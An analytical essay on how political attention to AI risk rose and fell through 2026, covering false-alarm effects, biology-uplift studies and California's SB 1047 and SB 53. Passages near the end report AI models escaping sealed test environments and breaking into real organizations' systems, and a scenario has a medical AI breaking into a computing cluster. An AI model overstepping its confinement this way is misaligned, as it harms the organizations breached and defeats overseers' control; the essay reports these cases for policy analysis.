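The American public doesn't seem to have got bored either. In Pew's surveys, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025. But people can worry about AI without paying it much attention, and few voters have ever ranked it among the most important issues. So perhaps the public never entered Downs's second stage, and the people alarmed in 2023 were mostly politicians, officials and journalists. Attention rose and fell as Downs described, but public boredom doesn't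 explain the pattern here.

The theories are more accurate about institutions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea by tracking organizational changes in the American federal government, and found that most came during or just after the peak of public concern. Britain and the United States founded their institutes at that point, and both survived a change of government, as Downs, and Baumgartner and Jones, would expect. Survival alone means little, though, because a new government can keep the staff and give them a different job.

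### A window too small for the laws attempted

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) accepts that a policy window opened and blames its poor results partly on the people who tried to use it. He was writing between Trump's election and inauguration, when California's governor had just vetoed the frontier AI safety bill SB 1047, Biden's AI order was in danger, and the EU had used up a lot of goodwill passing its AI Act. Leicht concluded that the window had been too small for safety campaigners' ambitions.

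In his view, the campaigners' basic problem was that they wanted laws against dangers that did not exist yet. Such a law creates paperwork and delay immediately, but its benefit is preventing a future disaster, so nobody's life gets noticeably better. To win support, campaigners have to describe the disaster vividly, and they may lose credibility if it is slow to arrive. The campaigners also needed allies. In Europe they ended up defending a huge bill full of other groups' demands, and in California they had the support of an actors' union, which critics could easily accuse of wanting to protect its members' jobs. Meanwhile, their opponents got to know one another and learned which attacks worked.

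Leicht thought the institutes were the real success of the period, because they built up expertise and met little resistance. He would have used more of the window of political attention to fund them and protect them in law. He acknowledges that this advice depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with visible warnings and later windows. Someone who thinks 2023 was the only chance would conclude that campaigners should have asked for more. The advice is also hard to follow, because Congress would have had to pass a law to protect the American institute from the next president, and such a law could have started the political fight he wanted to avoid.

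Soon after the Paris summit, Leicht added a second explanation in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI. They were glad to meet experts who could explain it, and the experts could also warn them about the risks. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had several such meetings before he set up the institute and the summit. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they believed. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so briefings no longer seemed neutral.

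Campaigners then had to persuade politicians in the ordinary way, and Leicht thought they had little to persuade them with. Voters supported safety rules in polls but cared more about other issues. Republicans saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, yet Democrats barely defended it. Cheap, dull measures can sometimes pass because both parties agree on them and the public doesn't notice, but the campaigners' demands were too expensive to pass this way.

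*The bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 forum post, disputes that politicians have heard the case and blames low awareness instead. It estimates, without survey data, that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the problem. Both accounts could be right, since a minister may have sat through many briefings on AI and the economy without ever discussing how people might lose control of AI.

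Leicht's forecasts have been only partly right. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. By then most Democrats in Congress with a record on AI were critical of it, although the party's ads about the industry were mostly about subjects other than safety. He was right that a new label would not be enough, since calling the subject "security" did not renew the Trump administration's interest in 2025.

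### Two forecasts and a game

Some people tried to predict how much attention governments would give to AI risk. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for advanced AI, meaning an event that would let everybody call for action without fear of looking foolish. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the testing organization Apollo Research, imagined a future with several alarms that nobody heeded. In one episode, a criminal uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. In another, a medical AI breaks into a large computing cluster and tries to recruit people for an experiment. People worry for a few days and then forget, as they do after an oil spill.

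Late in 2023, just after Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that such stories were already out of date because governments had reacted strongly to AI while it was still nearly harmless. He expected this to continue because people think ahead, AI improves gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate its dangers, and preventing deaths has broad public support. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

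Barnett's evidence held up poorly. Within 15 months, Trump had revoked the order and the summits had moved on to other topics. But the forecast runs to 2035, and Barnett was right that governments can act before a disaster. He worried more about hasty rules based on a poor understanding of the technology than about neglect, and that worry looked sensible in June 2026.

Hobbhahn's scenario hasn't had a proper test, because no AI-made virus has killed a thousand people. Governments did lose interest in AI risk, but no such incident had come first. When Hobbhahn published the scenario, the philosopher Stefan Schubert objected that people would react far more strongly than they do to oil spills, because AI is new, poorly understood and getting more powerful. The events of 2026 support Schubert, since officials reacted strongly to an AI ability that had not yet caused a catastrophe.

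A role-playing game came closer to what actually happened than either forecast did. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early on, then moved on to other goals. The paper suggests that real governments might also become complacent, and that only a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, might re-engage them.

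The paper described this pattern before attention fell, which is to its credit. But its evidence is the memories of the game's three senior facilitators, and it doesn't report how many of the 43 games went this way. The researchers also designed the game so that companies get ahead of governments that fail to plan, so slow governments are partly a product of the rules. The paper was also too pessimistic about what it would take to get governments interested again.

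### The return in June 2026

Whittlestone made a better guess in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, written after the Paris summit. She suggested that either a conspicuous failure or "a stunning new capability" might revive concern, and advised campaigners to have proposals ready for that moment. The stunning capability came with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was extremely good at finding flaws in software. People can repair such flaws or use them to break in, so a model like this is useful both to those who defend banks and power stations and to those who attack them.

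On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of special rules for AI, has no doubt that Mythos inspired it. Under the order, the National Security Agency and other security bodies can review frontier models before release. Companies are to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. In the order, Trump also praises the industry's freedom from burdensome regulation and explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

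Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed compulsory controls anyway. It used export law to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

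The episode started an argument about whether the voluntary reviews were really voluntary. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics complained that no leading company could realistically refuse, given how the government had already treated Anthropic in their dispute over military uses. They also objected that the tests would be classified and that companies could not appeal. In July, Chinese companies released powerful models that anyone could download. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict downloadable American models, and more than 100 companies signed it.

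Four days later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. (The Internet Governance Project counts 1,324 signatories, probably because more people signed later, and dates the letter two days earlier.)

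The Internet Governance Project argues that Anthropic's position is incoherent because slowing down requires cooperation with China, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. But wanting everyone to slow down is compatible with wanting to stay ahead until they do. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while both were still building them. A better objection is that, in practice, each step the United States takes to stay ahead gives China another reason to doubt an American offer to slow down together.

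In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November Amodei turned the call into proposals for legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

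In December Axios reported that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation he also made against Anthropic in 2025. But a mandatory wait between models would hurt the leading companies more than the competitors behind them, which could use the time to catch up.

### Did argument or capability bring attention back?

The timing strongly suggests that a new AI capability revived political attention. Campaigners had been asking for tests before release since at least 2023, but the Trump administration heard and rejected their arguments, and acted only after Mythos appeared. The order's contents also fit this explanation. Trump gave the reviews to agencies that deal with spying and cyberattacks, as one would expect if the worry was about a model that finds software flaws, rather than about extinction. Attention rose in 2023 for a similar reason, after the release of ChatGPT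 and GPT-4, although Bostrom's book had been available for nine years.

This is still an inference from the order of events. Nobody has published an account of who persuaded the president or how. The midterm elections were also five months away, and most voters in both parties thought the government was doing too little about AI.

Capability also can't explain whether governments will try to speed AI up or restrict it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in Nvidia's shares. A prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. Politicians paid close attention to AI that winter and concluded that America should go faster. A startling new model seems to draw politicians' attention to AI, but what they do next seems to depend on what they think AI is. They saw R1 as a rival's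 achievement and Mythos as something close to a weapon, which gave them reason both to guard it and to stay ahead of rivals. That would explain why the order of June 2026 both praises light regulation and sets up government reviews.

Argument also mattered because it helped prepare policies before officials needed them. By 2026 people had already worked out how a government might test a model before release, and the British and American institutes had been doing so by agreement with the companies since 2024. When the president wanted quick action, officials could adapt this method. The record supports this part of Kingdon's theory best. The export controls, by contrast, seem to have had no such preparation, and the government withdrew them after 18 days.

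So far the government has acted only on the danger that Mythos made visible. The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals concern another danger, still mostly a forecast, that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer control it. If attention fades again before Congress acts on it, the reviews may still survive, as institutions often do. A few security agencies would then apply secret tests, with no appeal and little public attention, which is very close to what Jones and Baumgartner call a policy monopoly.

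## Have early warnings made later ones harder to believe?

Campaigners had been warning about dangerous AI for years before Claude Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026. Some critics think the earlier warnings did harm, because people stop listening after several alarms with no disaster. In 2020, Critch and Krueger had already listed this among the ways debate could get worse.

A common first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model only in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and did not predict a disaster, but many headlines described the model as too dangerous to release.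 GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and people still cite it to mock newer warnings.

In *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* (Techdirt, 2024), communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that an "AI panic" began with the open letters and media tours of 2023. By Weiss-Blatt's account, campaigners frightened politicians into strict rules that the politicians later regretted. One of the main drafters of the EU's AI Act said that its reach was too broad, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Weiss-Blatt also points out that the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, which many people went on to use without catastrophe.

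Weiss-Blatt documents a political backlash, but doesn't show that failed predictions caused it. The drafter and the governor were worried that the rules would be unworkable, and a politician can oppose a law for that reason while believing the warning behind it. Also, the deadlines for most of the 2023 warnings hadn't passed by the end of 2024.

Leicht, who takes the risks seriously, makes a more careful version of the argument. He says policy organizations usually explained that any one disaster was unlikely but still worth preventing, but after a few hurried meetings and some press coverage, politicians remembered only the disaster. In his example, some decision-makers came to see AI-assisted biological weapons as a much more urgent danger than the evidence justified. When studies suggested that current models gave limited help, the campaigners who had stressed the danger lost credibility.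 Leicht doesn't name these decision-makers, so readers can't check the example.

### What a quiet year should do to trust

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or to be an alarmist who warns about things that carry no risk. The warner says that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening this year, and it doesn't happen. The chance of no disaster was 95% if the warner is reliable and 100% if the warner is an alarmist. The listener's trust should therefore fall from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1), which is about 49%.

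| Probability the listener heard | Chance of a quiet year if the warner is reliable | Trust after a quiet year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

If a reliable person warns of a 5% chance of disaster but a listener hears 90%, the listener will lose nearly all trust in that person when no disaster comes, because of a forecast the person never made. A comment under Weiss-Blatt's article shows how this can happen. The commenter remembered people predicting throughout 2023 that AI would wipe out humanity in 2024, but none of the warnings Weiss-Blatt quotes gives that date.

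Sometimes the warning itself gives no probability, so listeners aren't to blame for leaving it out. Weiss-Blatt, for example, quotes Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, as saying "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade!"

Careful warnings also reduce a listener's trust if there are enough of them. After ten separate 5% warnings and no disaster, trust should be about 37%. After 45, it should be about 9%, the same as after one failed 90% warning.

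Long-range forecasts are much harder to discredit. In the eight-week collaboration, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If that risk were spread evenly over the years, three years without a catastrophe would lower a listener's trust in the forecast only from 50% to 49.8%. Those three years would therefore also be very little support for the sceptics' view. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that the lack of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety when models keep getting more capable.

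### False alarms about tornadoes

Real listeners may not update their beliefs this neatly. The best evidence on how they react comes from American tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms and the National Weather Service records them.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turned out false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The study didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

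Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real tornado warning what they had done in response. When a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. But residents didn't seem to know the ratio. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

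A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern United States. The share of local warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, there may have been too little contrast between places to reveal an effect, because the average share in respondents' counties was about 88%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false.

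Lim and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, in which participants used forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's icy roads. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions, which supports Leicht's worry about probabilities being lost. Barnes, in a student paper on tornado warnings, cites research suggesting that false alarms may not reduce credibility if the public understands the reason for them.

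These effects probably don't carry over to AI exactly. Tornado warnings expire within about an hour and come from one agency, which asks people to go to a safe room. Warnings about AI may not expire for decades and come from rival groups, which often ask for expensive laws. Listeners therefore get little of the repeated feedback from which they could learn to ignore an alarm. The link between trust and perceived false alarms seems more likely to carry over, so people who already distrust AI companies or campaigners may remember more failed warnings than there were.

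No survey seems to have measured whether people have lost trust in those who warn about AI. The Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC polls measured trust in companies, government or the parties, or worry about AI itself. That worry has held steady in Pew's surveys since 2023, though one would expect it to have fallen if the public had tired of false alarms. Politicians may have reacted differently, but the only evidence about them is testimony like Leicht's.

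### The test case of biology

Researchers have since run a controlled experiment relevant to Leicht's example of biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

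Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

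In September 2026, however, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) said that the company was treating the model as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

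The experiment and the company can both be right, because they were answering different questions. Hong and colleagues estimated how much AI helped the average novice. Anthropic asks whether it can safely assume that a model would not give serious help to somebody dangerous. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and says it "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they had. It did much the same in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the experiment. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody dangerous.

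The experiment couldn't rule that out either. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Opus 5.5 also came out 13 months after the experiment ended, and models had improved by then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling anything. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Participants' lack of manual skill was therefore not the only obstacle. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those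 mistakes. Nobody has published a repeat of the full experiment with the newer models, so we don't know how much more they would help.

The experiment does weaken some of the evidence behind Anthropic's decision. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, but both tasks were computer-based. Hong and colleagues think such tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a similar gap among professional scientists.

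Caution also has drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology.

News coverage in September showed how easily someone who read only the headlines could remember such a precaution as a foiled attack. Anthropic announced that it had blocked users whose research could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one had wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The AP, CBS and CNN headlines all included "could" or "possible", but *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) adds that the users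 in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists, and that the company could not be certain whether anyone had intended harm.

### Warnings have to come before proof

People who issue warnings reply that a warning is useless once the proof has arrived. The clearest proof that AI can help a novice make a biological weapon would be an attack. The next clearest would be an experiment in which novices succeeded with a model's help, and by then that model might already be public.

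A warning that prevents harm can also look like a false alarm. In the same comment under Weiss-Blatt's article, the reader mocks people who think the Y2K computer bug did little damage because programmers had spent years fixing it. But programmers did fix a great many systems, and we can't tell from the limited damage alone whether the danger was small or the repairs were good.

This reply doesn't justify every warning. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce deaths by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would lead to about as many deaths as the better detection prevented. Issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes wouldn't reduce deaths either. If AI is at all similar, people who warn about it should worry about both false alarms and missed dangers.

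It also matters whether the people giving warnings have been right before. The table lists some well-known warnings about AI, followed by two well-known dismissals.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models will produce propaganda and spam | OpenAI, 2019 | Little sign of it with GPT-2; by 2026 Anthropic had caught state-sponsored propagandists using its models |
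| AI will help unskilled people carry out serious cyberattacks | Many safety campaigners, by 2023 | Happened by 2026, according to Anthropic |
| AI systems will get out of the environments that people confine them to | Yudkowsky and others, from the 2000s | Happened in tests in 2026 |
| AI will help novices make biological weapons | Many safety campaigners, by 2023 | Unresolved |
| AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Wrong; hospitals still needed them in 2021 |
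| AI fakes will swing the elections of 2024 | Many commentators, 2023 | Researchers found little sign of it |
| No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Yann LeCun, 2022 | Wrong within about a year |
| No AI will reliably get A grades in an economist's exams before 2029 | Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | GPT-4 got an A two months later |

The most striking cases are those in which AI models escaped their test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the real systems of three organizations. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.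 In December 2024, Leicht still listed AI that could escape its users among the technologies that "do not yet exist". These were tests of hacking ability, so the escapes are evidence that models can get out, but not that they have goals of their own.

The table is not a fair sample, because people remember the most dramatic successes and failures, and either side could make a longer list that favored it. In these few cases, though, the warnings about what AI would be able to do have mostly come true, and the dismissals were wrong about the same thing. The warnings that most clearly failed were about elections and jobs, where the outcome also depended on how voters and employers responded. None of the forecasts that came true was about a catastrophe, so a good record on capabilities is only a limited reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

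## Does the quality of debate change what governments do?

Bad debate about AI risk matters most if it leads governments to make worse decisions. This is hard to test because debate tends to be worst when other pressures also affect the outcome. A bill that would cost large companies money attracts lobbyists, who may exaggerate what it would do. Supporters respond angrily, and politicians facing an election get nervous. If the bill then fails, the exaggerations may have caused the failure, or the companies' influence may have caused it and the exaggerations were a side effect. A startling new AI model can also change both the debate and the votes within weeks.

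An ideal test would compare two similar legislatures that considered the same bill, where only one debated it well. The nearest case is a pair of California bills that had the same sponsor and went to the same governor. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by adapting one of these with a large amount of computing, at a cost of more than $10 million.

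The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and make sure it could shut the model down quickly. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026 it would also have needed an independent audit every year. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within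 72 hours, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the company could face a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would be $10 million and then $30 million.

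### An argument about a moving text

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions of Wiener's bill between March and August, so people were sometimes arguing about wording that had changed.

The debate over SB-1047 was bad-tempered. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quotes Wiener as saying "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and wrote "EA just doing EA things." Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, suggested that venture capitalists would probably oppose it whatever it contained. Both men attributed their opponents' views to the group those opponents belonged to.

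Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compared four of the opponents' main claims with the text.

| Claim | What the bill required | Was it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which the text defined as less than practical certainty; in the final version, reasonable care | False |
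| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | At first, statements under penalty of perjury, a crime that requires a deliberate lie; in the final version, only civil penalties for lying | False, and later out of date |
| The shutdown rule would end open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded | The June version was unclear; the final version covered only models under the developer's control | Arguable, then out of date |
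| The bill would impose its duties on start-ups and academics | Duties only for developers above the $100 million or $10 million thresholds | False |

Brookings looked only at opponents' mistakes, but Wiener seems to have made one too. In July he insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a company neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then happened. According to Brookings, the bill then allowed suits over negligence before any harm, and Wiener accepted a limit on such suits in August at Anthropic's request. The Brookings account of that limit also looks a little too simple, because although the largest fines in the final text depended on harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop a violation.

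Some objections rested on an accurate reading of the bill. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't stop people from removing its safeguards, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous one was not reasonable care. Companies might then release fewer models, which would hurt small firms that build on them, even though the bill imposed no duties on those firms. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, supported the aim of making developers accountable but pointed out that public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models. Andrew Ng and others wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fake pornography, rather than the models themselves. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those uses.

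That last disagreement was worth having. Rules about use make sense for a bank that refuses loans using AI, because the bank can be sued. They do much less against a terrorist who has downloaded a model, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in a supporters' account of the fight.

### The votes, the lobbying and the veto

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the campaign against it, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. The campaign may have lost the bill some votes, but it didn't stop the legislature from passing it.

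Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders signed Y Combinator's letter against it. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Anthropic after the August amendments.

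Nobody can say how much the companies spent on this one bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google and Meta spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but that sum covers dozens of bills. Google spent far more that summer, though CalMatters (2024) links that spending to bills that would have made it pay news publishers.

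Opponents also relied on one another's authority. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known computer scientist at Stanford, wrote an opinion piece about the shutdown rule. A letter from members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill both cited it. OpenAI then wrote to oppose the bill. According to Lovely in *Lies and deception*, it gave few arguments of its own but cited Pelosi and her colleagues, though Fortune (2024) reports that it did argue that AI rules should come from the federal government. A legislator counting opponents would have found several, though some of them were relying on the same article. The Astral Codex Ten account also notes that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. The sources for that account campaigned for the bill, as did Lovely.

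In his veto message, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not use any of the four claims that Brookings examined. He accepted that California should act before a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach might well be justified. He gave three main reasons for the veto:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give people a false sense of security.
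- It took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- Rules should follow from evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom's first reason describes the bill's text accurately. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold each year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. That reason is still odd, because the bill's opponents mostly feared that it would reach small developers. Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that anyone held the view Newsom gave. His second reason is much closer to what Ng and other critics had argued.

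Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than the ones he gave. Several technology investors had given him large donations, and one of them, Ron Conway, had helped him survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Georgetown's CSET notes that observers considered lobbying and opposition from Congress key factors in the veto. Newsom described SB 1047 as the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he was serious, private access mattered more than the public argument.

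The evidence that bad debate changed the bill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it killed the bill. Brookings thinks the false claim about guarantees probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard, and Wiener dropped the perjury clause after the claims about jail. Those changes weakened the bill or left it much the same, and they didn't satisfy the people who had asked for them.

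Accurate information about public opinion didn't stop Newsom from vetoing the bill either. Opponents had published a poll with slanted questions, so people from both sides agreed on fair wording for another, which was an unusually good piece of debate. The new poll found that Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

The failure of a second AI bill in 2024 also suggests that an AI bill can fail without a toxic argument. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* describes the bill, which targeted discrimination by AI and so addressed present harms rather than catastrophe. It drew less anger from technology companies than SB 1047 did, but nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California.

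### Why did SB 53 pass?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Li, a prominent critic of the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that employees be free to report dangers, and that the state collect reports of accidents. In July Wiener added several of these ideas to the next bill, SB 53, which until then had mainly protected employees who reported dangers.

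| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
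| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The change in the text could explain the result by itself. The leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety plans, so SB 53 mostly required them to keep that promise. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and some trade groups opposed the bill, but there was no campaign on the scale of the one in 2024.

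The narrower text may have caused the calmer tone, since people have less reason to exaggerate the dangers of a bill that requires little of them. The timing had changed too. Congress had just refused to block state AI laws, and Newsom had publicly promised to work on a replacement. The expert report probably helped by giving him a respectable reason to sign, which he had said in his veto message he wanted. But the text, tone, opposition and timing all changed at once, so we can't tell from one pair of bills which mattered most.

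In a third case, New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Again, the governor accepted disclosure requirements and resisted heavier obligations. This supports the view that a bill's content matters more than how civil the debate about it is.

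In June 2024, Dario Amodei said it was too early for regulation of the kind in SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by November he was asking Congress for outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which would go further than SB 1047. Two more years of progress in AI explain that change better than anything in the public argument about the bill.

### A loud coalition that won

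The fight over SB 1047 made it easier for AI safety advocates to form some unlikely alliances. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball urged them not to join forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation, because he thought the result would be a general anti-technology movement. Astral Codex Ten was more open to the idea and noted that socialist magazines had covered the bill sympathetically. Some socialists had thought that warnings of extinction were marketing for AI companies, but they had now seen the people who gave those warnings fight the companies.

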